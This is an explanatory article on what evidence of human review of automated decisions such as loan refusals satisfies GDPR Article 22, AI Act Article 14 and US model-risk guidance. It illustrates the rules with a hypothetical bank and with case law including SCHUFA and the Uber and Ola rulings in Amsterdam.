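# Human Review of AI Outputs as Regulatory Evidence: the EU AI Act, the GDPR and US Model-Risk Guidance

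## What human review of AI outputs is, and which rules require it

Human review of an AI output means that a person examines the output and has the power to accept, change or reject it. Banks, employers and public agencies make decisions about people with the help of outputs such as credit scores, rankings of job applicants and recommendations to stop benefit payments. They often state that a person checks these outputs before they take effect. Three sets of rules are relevant to assessing that claim: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law; Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence; and the guidance on "model risk" that US banking agencies issue to the banks they supervise.

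None of the GDPR, the EU AI Act and the US model-risk guidance requires a bank to have a person check every loan decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions about people, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation may add a reviewer to stay outside the restriction. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee certain AI systems while those systems are in use. The US guidance recommends that experts challenge a bank's models. An organisation that relies on human review under any of these rules may have to prove that the review happened, and the evidence it needs depends on the rule.

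### A bank with nine minutes a case

A hypothetical bank lends to consumers in the EU and belongs to a US banking group with more than $30 billion in assets, so all three bodies of rules concern it. A statistical model scores each loan application and recommends refusing 1,000 a week. Five reviewers check these recommendations, each with 30 hours a week for the task, which allows nine minutes per case.

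The average of nine minutes per case has to cover opening the file, reading it, reaching a view and writing down the reasons. When one reviewer is on leave, the average falls to 7.2 minutes. If 100 of the week's cases are complicated and take half an hour each, the other 900 get six minutes and forty seconds. Reviewers never see applications that the model recommends approving, so this review cannot catch mistaken approvals. The nine-minute figure also comes from a staffing plan, so it shows only how much time reviewers had available for each case, and the time they actually spent would have to be measured.

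### In the loop and on the loop

The bank in the example has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an output before the bank uses it. No refusal letter goes out until a reviewer has confirmed the refusal. A human on the loop instead monitors a system as it runs and can step in. The bank's letters would then go out automatically while a supervisor watched, say, the daily refusal rate and paused the system if something looked wrong.

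With a human on the loop, nobody looks at an individual applicant's file unless an alarm leads them to it, and a supervisor who watches totals will not notice that a clerk left a zero off one applicant's salary. With a human in the loop, somebody at least has that file on the screen. However, the supervisor may spot a broken data feed within the hour, while five reviewers working through separate queues each see a few odd files and dismiss them. A bank can use both kinds of oversight.

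Neither term describes what people do in the role. A reviewer who confirms 200 refusals without opening a single file is still "in the loop" as the phrase is usually used.

### A decision, a system, a model

The rules also differ in what they require a person to examine. Article 22 concerns a single output and the decision that follows from it, such as whether someone with the power to change an applicant's refusal actually considered her case. Article 14 concerns a system in use, and the people who oversee it must be able to notice when it goes wrong and stop it. The US guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for review of a model as a whole, which need not involve looking at any applicant's file. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who have the standing to get the model changed, at every stage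 from development to monitoring.

A good validation report on a model does not show that each of its outputs is sound. Suppose a bank's experts test its lending model thoroughly and find that 95% of its refusals are sound. If the model refuses 1,000 applicants a week, 50 of them still receive an unsound refusal, and the report does not identify them. Validation also usually includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, but the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Evidence about the model is therefore weakest for refused applicants, whose cases the reviewers handle. The Federal Reserve also points out that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it.

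Careful case reviews prove just as little about the model. Each reviewer sees 200 refusals a week, one at a time, and no approvals. If the model scores part-time workers a few points too low, each refusal may look defensible, and the fault will appear only when someone compares thousands of scores across groups. Case reviews also don't prove that anyone is overseeing the system. All five reviewers could work conscientiously on a day when the model was running on last month's data, without being able to tell or to switch the model off.

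Evidence for the different rules can overlap. If the same employee reviews individual cases and can also halt the system, one log that records both activities may serve under both EU rules. Records of overrides, which are reviewers' decisions to depart from the AI output, are also valuable to the experts who examine the model. The Federal Reserve treats feedback from a model's users as material for improving it. But overrides do not amount to effective challenge until the experts have analysed them and had the power to act on what they found.

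### Evidence of a process and evidence of a review

If a regulator asks the bank to prove that people review its refusals, the bank will probably produce a written policy, a demonstration of the screen with the approval button, and a list of staff who attended a training course. These are worth having because they show that a review process exists. But to show that someone reviewed a particular person's application on a particular day, the bank needs records of individual reviews.

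The policy is the weakest evidence, since the bank could have written it without hiring any reviewers. The approval button at least leaves a log entry when pressed, but the entry proves only that someone pressed it. If the software holds back every refusal letter until someone presses the button, the log will contain 1,000 entries a week whether reviewers are careful or read nothing.

Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers (organisations that develop an AI system or place it on the market) and deployers (organisations that use one) to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 it has required them to take measures to support that literacy. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act, describes the change as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Training records may now help an organisation satisfy Article 4, which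 makes them easier to overrate. An attendance list does not show that someone who took the course later read a particular application.

A trace of a review is more specific. For one refused applicant, it would include which reviewer opened the file and when, what the screen displayed, and what the reviewer decided and why. These data, stored together, make up a review record. Auditors make much the same distinction between design effectiveness (whether a control would work if people carried it out as described) and operating effectiveness (whether people did carry it out over a period). In the US guidance, the Federal Reserve likewise expects a bank's internal auditors, where it has them, to evaluate both whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective and whether staff have put the related policies into practice.

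Some traces are stronger evidence of review than others. An override whose stated reason refers to a payslip in the file is hard to write without having read the file, unless software also drafts the reasons. A reviewer can confirm an output with the reason "agree with model" in two seconds, without reading the file. Missing traces do not prove that nobody did the work, since a conscientious reviewer may have left no record. But then neither the bank nor a regulator can distinguish her from a colleague who confirmed everything unread.

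### The legal position in December 2026

Of the three rules, only Article 22 of the GDPR now binds the bank when it handles refusals. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and a breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would shift Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That part of the proposal may already have failed. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where member state governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed their common position on 21 October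 2026, and the Council announced it the same day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later White reported, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations between the institutions could start once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until an amendment takes effect, organisations have to work with Article 22 as it stands.

A separate law with a similar name, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is already in force. This law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the categories of AI that the Act regulates strictly. For stand-alone systems, which include those for consumer credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices,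 they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay also applies to Article 14 and to deployers' duties to assign people to oversight. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to the slow creation of national bodies and procedures for assessing systems. The content of Article 14 seems unchanged, since none of the eleven changes to the Act listed in the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* rewrites that article.

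The bank's present model may not fall under Article 14 in December 2027. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as whether someone has substantially modified the system. A bank that left its credit model unchanged could keep it outside Article 14 for years, while a competitor that launched a similar model in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which matters for anyone whose benefit claim is processed by an older system.

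In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter known as SR 26-2, replaced both SR 11-7, which had been the reference text since April 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

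SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. Lacking a record of effective challenge is therefore not an offence in itself, but it could cause problems for a bank whose unexamined model had caused serious losses. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banking organisations with over $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller ones only if their models are unusually widespread or complex or their business goes beyond ordinary community banking. SR 11-7 had no such threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes.

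The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Federal Reserve says it excluded them because both are new and changing fast, and it leaves each bank to work out suitable controls through its own governance. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reported that the agencies had promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. The statistical credit model in the example falls within SR 26-2. If the bank replaced it with a language model that read applications and drafted the refusals, the guidance would not cover the new model, but Article 22 would still apply to each refused applicant.

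## Deciding whether a decision is solely automated under GDPR Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In the loan example, the duty falls on the bank because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A regulator judging the bank's refusals would ask whether there was a decision, whether its effect was serious enough, and whether a person was meaningfully involved in making it. If nobody was, the bank needs one of three exceptions and must usually provide safeguards for the applicant as well.

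The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note on the leading case by the law firm Bristows. The prohibition therefore applies even if the applicant does not object. If a bank let its model refuse 1,000 applicants a week and no exception applied, each refusal would be a breach.

### A decision with a significant effect

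The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU interprets the word broadly. A loan refusal clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether calculating a credit score also qualifies, and the outcome of the SCHUFA case, discussed below, depended on that question.

A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract or stopping a housing benefit. Nobody has a legal right to a loan, so the bank's refusals come under Article 22 through the words "similarly significantly affects". Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The law firm Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises the regulators' view that the effect must be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention.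 This threshold is not high, as one of the CJEU's cases on automated decisions began with a mobile phone contract that would have cost the customer €10 a month.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, WP251rev.01) set out the regulators' test for human involvement. Oversight of a decision must be more than a token gesture, and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until May 2018, when the European Data Protection Board replaced it and endorsed the guidelines.

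At the bank, authority means a reviewer can change a refusal to an approval and the approval stands. If every override needs a manager's signature and managers rarely sign, the reviewer has little authority, even if her job description includes the power to override. Competence means she understands what the score measures and what it leaves out, and can judge whether a payslip contradicts it. A retrained call-centre clerk may be more competent in this sense than a senior banker.

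Whether a reviewer can meet the requirement to consider all the relevant data depends largely on the software. If the screen shows only a score and a recommended refusal, even a skilled reviewer with full authority cannot meet the test, because she has nothing to weigh against the recommendation. She needs the application, the supporting documents and any explanation the applicant gave. She also has to read them. Nine minutes may be enough if the applicant is a salaried employee with one bank account, but far too little if the applicant is a self-employed builder with three years of accounts.

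The Working Party anticipated that organisations would add people for show. Under its guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. In the guidelines' loan example, Article 22 does not apply when a person decides whether to grant the loan with the help of an automatically produced profile. It does apply when an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result without any prior and meaningful human assessment. The hypothetical bank has arranged its process to look like the human decision, but the process works like the automated one if its reviewers confirm refusals without reading them.

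The guidelines set no minimum time per case or share of overrides, so a controller cannot pass the test just by meeting a numerical threshold. They recommend that a controller carrying out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, record in it how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage. Like a written policy, that assessment covers only the intended process and cannot replace review records.

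The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed the same problem in a September 2025 TechDispatch paper on human oversight of automated decision-making. The paper questions the common assumption that a person overseeing a system will notice and correct its errors, and treats oversight as something an organisation has to design and support. The Supervisor has no power over a private bank, but the paper is a good indication of how sceptical a European regulator may be. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information shows it is wrong, support that scepticism.

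### Exceptions, and human intervention on request

A controller may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

The Working Party reads "necessary" narrowly in the contract exception, which is the one a lender would naturally turn to. An automated decision is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. The Working Party accepts in its guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have no practical way of drawing up a shortlist without automation. The hypothetical bank would struggle to make that argument about 1,000 refusals a week, since it already employs five people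 to review them. Consent is also difficult to rely on, because it must be free and an applicant who can only get a loan by agreeing to an automated decision has little choice.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the controller to offer safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

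Human intervention under Article 22(3) is separate from the review that takes a decision outside Article 22, which must happen in every case before the decision takes effect. The intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks for it. Under the guidelines, the person who intervenes must also have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added.

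Suppose the bank dismissed its five reviewers, sent refusals automatically and opened an appeals desk with excellent staff. If 30 of the week's 1,000 applicants appealed, nobody would have considered the refusals sent to the other 970. The desk would be a proper safeguard under Article 22(3), but the refusals would still be solely automated, and the bank would need an exception to make them.

Wrongly assuming that Article 22 does not apply is probably the more dangerous mistake. A bank that believes its reviewers take it outside Article 22 may see no need for an exception, an appeals route or an explanation of the score. If a court later finds that the review was token, the bank will have none of these, and every refusal made that way will have been unlawful. Offering human intervention on request, even where the bank thinks Article 22 does not apply, would limit the harm to applicants, but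 the bank would still lack an exception.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

A lender can also fall under Article 22 because of the weight it gives to a score produced by another company. *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023, case C-634/21) is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ challenged the authority in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

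The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit agency's automated calculation of a person's likely ability to pay is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Wiesbaden court found that a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

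The CJEU treated the credit score as a decision mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, because the agency would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the lender, but the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision places the duty to explain it on the agency, which has the information.

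The ruling's implications for human review are open to dispute. Law360's commentary takes it to mean that bank employees' involvement, where there was any, did not help because they followed the score nearly every time. That goes somewhat beyond what the CJEU had to decide. The case was about the agency's duties, and the court did not examine what any bank employee had read or considered, or say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. An introductory note by Noguera places the judgment in the context of scores that estimate future payment capacity, but nothing in the court's reasoning seems to limit it to credit. A recruitment firm that ranks candidates for employers could be in SCHUFA's position.

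As the law firm Michalsons notes, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring. The Wiesbaden court had expressed serious doubts about whether the German provision was compatible with the GDPR when it referred the case, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

In the loan example, the bank runs its own model, so there is no third party and the ruling does not apply directly. The bank could argue that the gap the CJEU worried about does not exist, since the organisation that refuses the applicant also holds the scoring data. An applicant's lawyer could reply that a recommendation that becomes a refusal 995 times out of 1,000 is effectively a decision. That argument has some merit, but careful reviewers would also override only 0.5% of recommendations if the model were right 99.5% of the time. The bank would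 need other evidence to distinguish careful review from automatic acceptance of the model's recommendations.

If the bank bought its scores from an agency, its reviewers' behaviour would affect the agency's legal position as well as the bank's. If lenders weigh the score against payslips and bank statements, and often depart from it, the agency can argue that they do not draw strongly on it. The agency cannot know this without asking, so it is likely to ask lenders for figures on how often their reviewers depart from the score.

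### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining the result

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The CJEU explained what that requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness insufficient in an automated assessment.

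The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because she could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the controller claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not rule out access in advance for all cases involving a trade secret.

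A bank might adequately explain a refused loan by telling the applicant that the model gave most weight to her income and two missed payments, and that it would have recommended approval if she had earned €400 more a month. She could then contest the decision, for example by pointing out that the bank had left a regular bonus out of her recorded salary. The same explanation would help a reviewer challenge the model's recommendation. If a bank cannot tell an applicant why the model scored her as it did, it has probably not told its reviewers either, and they can hardly evaluate a recommendation without knowing its basis.

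A controller that shows a person made the decision therefore avoids the prohibition. It can also argue that Article 15(1)(h) does not require it to explain the logic of its model. Taxi drivers in Amsterdam faced this argument when they tried to find out why an app had cut off their access.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021. They also led a group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver in three cases against Uber and its competitor Ola in the Netherlands, where both companies had European entities (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The drivers wanted fuller access to their personal data and an explanation of any decisions the companies had made by algorithm. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on all three cases in March 2021.

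One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that software looked for signs of fraud but did not deactivate anyone permanently. When the software flagged a driver, a specialised risk team investigated by hand. Internal protocols required the team to examine the facts and confirm or rule out fraud, and two members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

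The District Court accepted this account. The drivers had not offered enough evidence to contradict it, but Uber held all the evidence that could have done so. The court found that people had made the decisions, so Article 22 did not apply. The software could also block a driver temporarily without human involvement, but the court considered such a block too brief to affect the driver significantly.

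By contrast, the District Court found that Ola had used an automated process to make deductions from drivers' earnings, with no human involvement, and ordered it to explain the logic. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right to an explanation.

A separate order against Uber is a poor precedent on human review because it was a default judgment. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in April 2021 the same court treated Uber's dismissal of several drivers as solely automated and told the company to restore their accounts within a week. Uber had not appeared to defend the case, so the court never weighed evidence about what Uber's staff did.

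On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the District Court's finding on the fraud deactivations. Uber still relied on its risk team in Kraków, but the judges asked what the team had contributed. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The team had no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, and Uber had told each driver that the decision was final and reactivation impossible, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court concluded that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, in the words of Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The deactivations were therefore solely automated, and their effect was significant because the drivers had lost their income from the app.

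The appeal court ruled against Uber because it described a procedure but produced too little evidence that anyone had followed it with real influence on the outcome. The court did not find that the staff in Kraków had been careless or had never opened a file, and they may have investigated each driver thoroughly. The procedure required two employees to agree, but two people can approve a recommendation without reading it almost as easily as one can.

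The guidelines require consideration of all the relevant data. Whether that includes a conversation depends on the case, so the ruling should not be read as a duty to interview people before every adverse decision. An accusation of fraud may depend on facts that only the driver knows, such as why he took an odd route. A loan refusal based on documented income may not require a conversation, but a reviewer who has never contacted an applicant about an unclear file would need to explain why.

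The Court of Appeal ruled on the other two cases on the same day. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* page on the Uber ruling, the data access case against Uber concerned its system for matching drivers with passengers, its upfront pricing and its calculation of average ratings. The Ola case concerned a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* account of that appeal. The court treated these processes as automated decisions too, so drivers could demand information about them. Both companies had invoked trade secrets, but the court refused to let them withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. The dispute over compliance continued, and Eurofound records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023.

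### Who has to prove that a review took place

Between 2021 and 2023 the drivers gained no further insight into how Uber's risk team worked. The result changed because the appeal court expected Uber to substantiate its account, while the District Court had expected the drivers to cast doubt on it. The appeal court's approach fits the GDPR better. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, makes the controller responsible for complying with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawful, fair and transparent processing, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that compliance. Article 24 extends the duty to demonstrate compliance to the whole regulation, including Article 22.

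The CJEU applied these provisions to the burden of proof in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), a data-breach case decided a week after SCHUFA. Hackers had stolen personal data from the Bulgarian tax agency, and the people affected claimed compensation. The court held that the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. It has not yet ruled that a controller must prove meaningful human involvement, but it would be odd to hold otherwise, because a rejected loan applicant has no way of knowing who opened her file, and the bank could know by keeping records.

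In practice, an applicant needs to show little more than that the bank runs a scoring model and refused her. The bank then has to explain how it decided her case. If it says only that two trained employees check every refusal, its case would be about as strong as Uber's in 2023. To do better, it would have to identify the reviewer, show what training and authority they had, produce the material they saw, and show that such reviews sometimes change the result. Uber's risk team should have known how many of the drivers flagged by the software its staff had cleared, and that figure could perhaps have strengthened its case.

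The Amsterdam rulings do not bind courts in other member states, and a court elsewhere may require less evidence. But a bank that designs its records to satisfy only the most lenient EU court is taking an unnecessary risk, because it cannot create evidence for a review after the review is over.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from February, reproduces the Commission's wording. The article would have stated that a decision may be based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The contract exception would have applied even if the decision could be made another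 way.

The new opening matters less than the change to the contract exception, because a rule that permits solely automated decisions in only three situations still forbids them in all others. Today, if the bank claims that automation is necessary, its five reviewers are evidence against that claim. Under the Commission's version, the fact that people could decide these applications would no longer count against the bank. It could then send refusals automatically, but would still have to provide human intervention to applicants who asked for it, because the proposal left the safeguards in Article 22(3) unchanged. Reviewing every refusal would become optional in many cases where it is now the safest way to comply.

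The member states disliked the new structure. EDRi welcomed its apparent removal from the first Council draft, and a later draft of 21 May 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) restored the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision to the opening of the article. But the May draft still makes the contract exception wider than it is in present law. Its recital on Article 22 keeps the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision under this exception even if a human could also take it. The recital adds that where several automated methods work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

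The governments had hoped to agree in June, but a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the trade association AAVIT. The governments reached their common position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German complaints he describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. The October mandate is a better basis than the May draft for planning around the new Article 22 because it is the later text.

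The Council cannot change the article alone, because Parliament has an equal say under the ordinary legislative procedure, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* notes. Parliament's draft report of June 2026 largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027.

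### The tests in the UK and California

The UK has already loosened its version of the rule. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, inserted by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and in force since February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. That factor resembles the SCHUFA question of how heavily a lender relies on a score.

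The British test is worded much like the European one, but failing it has less serious consequences. UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless they rest on sensitive data, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender whose review turned out to be token would have broken the law only if it had also failed to provide these safeguards. An EU lender in the same position would also need an exception to Article 22's general prohibition.

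California's privacy regulator has written the most specific definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions such as hiring or lending, and businesses that use the technology for these decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Human involvement is sufficient only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that doesn't meet this standard must give people notice and, in general, a way to opt out, though it can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Many bank loans will fall outside these rules because the California statute exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers.

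The Californian conditions are close to those in WP251rev.01, and they usefully describe what the reviewer must know and do. An EU bank could use them as a checklist, but even if its written procedures met them, it would still have to prove that its reviewers had met them in a given case.

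## Assigning and documenting human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the lending model itself and whether people can oversee it while the bank uses it. The article applies only to high-risk systems and takes effect for credit scoring in December 2027.

### Why human review does not make a system low-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example. Although meaningful review takes a refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR, employing reviewers does not take the bank's model off the Annex III list, because the category depends on what the provider intends the system for. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification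 of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so has no effect on its classification.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. The first three are that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The fourth is that it detects departures from earlier decision patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. At the bank, software that copied the salary from a scanned payslip into the applicant's file might qualify.

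Human involvement can help a provider argue that its system meets one of these conditions. For example, the claim that software improves completed work is more plausible if a credit officer assesses each application before the software processes it. But under the draft guidelines, as quoted by Data Protection Report (2026), a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the guidelines interpret all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that an employer's tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even if a human makes the final one.

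The bank cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption for its lending model in any case. As Hogan Lovells points out, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and estimating from an applicant's data whether she will repay is profiling.

A vendor of general-purpose AI cannot easily avoid the category either. Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote those uses. The guidelines are not binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

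Providers judge for themselves whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies. They must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see it. The 2026 amending regulation kept that duty but shortened the entry providers make in the public EU database, so they no longer have to summarise their reasons there. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to tell when a provider has relied on human review to claim the exemption.

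### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the article as amended in 2026. The article's first paragraph requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A screen that shows reviewers only a score and a recommended refusal would probably breach this duty.

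Under Article 14(2), human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider selling a model to assist credit officers can foresee that busy officers will start confirming every recommendation without reading it. It is unsettled whether this legally counts as misuse, but a provider would be unwise to assume it never happens.

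Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For instance, a provider could build a screen that shows which factors lowered the score, and tell the bank to send borderline cases to a senior officer. Some providers will be tempted to rely mostly on instructions to the deployer, because adding a sentence to a manual costs less than building a better interface.

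Article 14(4) then lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A reviewer should know, for example, that the model learned from very few self-employed applicants.
2. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions in particular systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, which is what the bank's model does. Awareness is a modest goal, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it.
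3. They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 412 means little to a reviewer who does not know whether ten points below the cut-off is a wide gap or a narrow one.
4. They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If confirming a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes fifteen fields, the ability exists but few reviewers will use it.
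5. They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. For a lending model, that presumably means that no more refusals go out and applications wait for people to decide them.

Article 14 does not seem to require one person to have all five abilities. The bank could let its reviewers override individual outputs and let a supervisor who watches the data feeds stop the model. If only that supervisor can stop the model, the bank needs a substitute when she is on holiday.

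### No general duty to review each output

Article 14 requires that a person be able to override a credit refusal, but it does not require anyone to review each refusal before it is sent. A human on the loop can therefore be enough. Article 14(5) supports this reading because it requires a check of individual outputs for only one type of biometric system, and lawmakers did not extend that requirement to credit scoring.

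A bank that wants to rely on this reading should first check the provider's instructions, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system in accordance with them. If the instructions require a credit officer to read every file before a refusal, the bank breaches the Act by skipping files, even though Article 14 alone might not have required anyone to read them. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's autonomy, so the provider of a model that sends out refusals by itself will need stronger safeguards than the provider of one that advises a reviewer.

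The AI Act also leaves the GDPR intact, which the European Union restated when it amended the Act in 2026. A supervisor who monitored the model and could stop it might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but if no one reviewed the refusals, each would still be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Two people for a biometric match

The exception in Article 14(5) concerns remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

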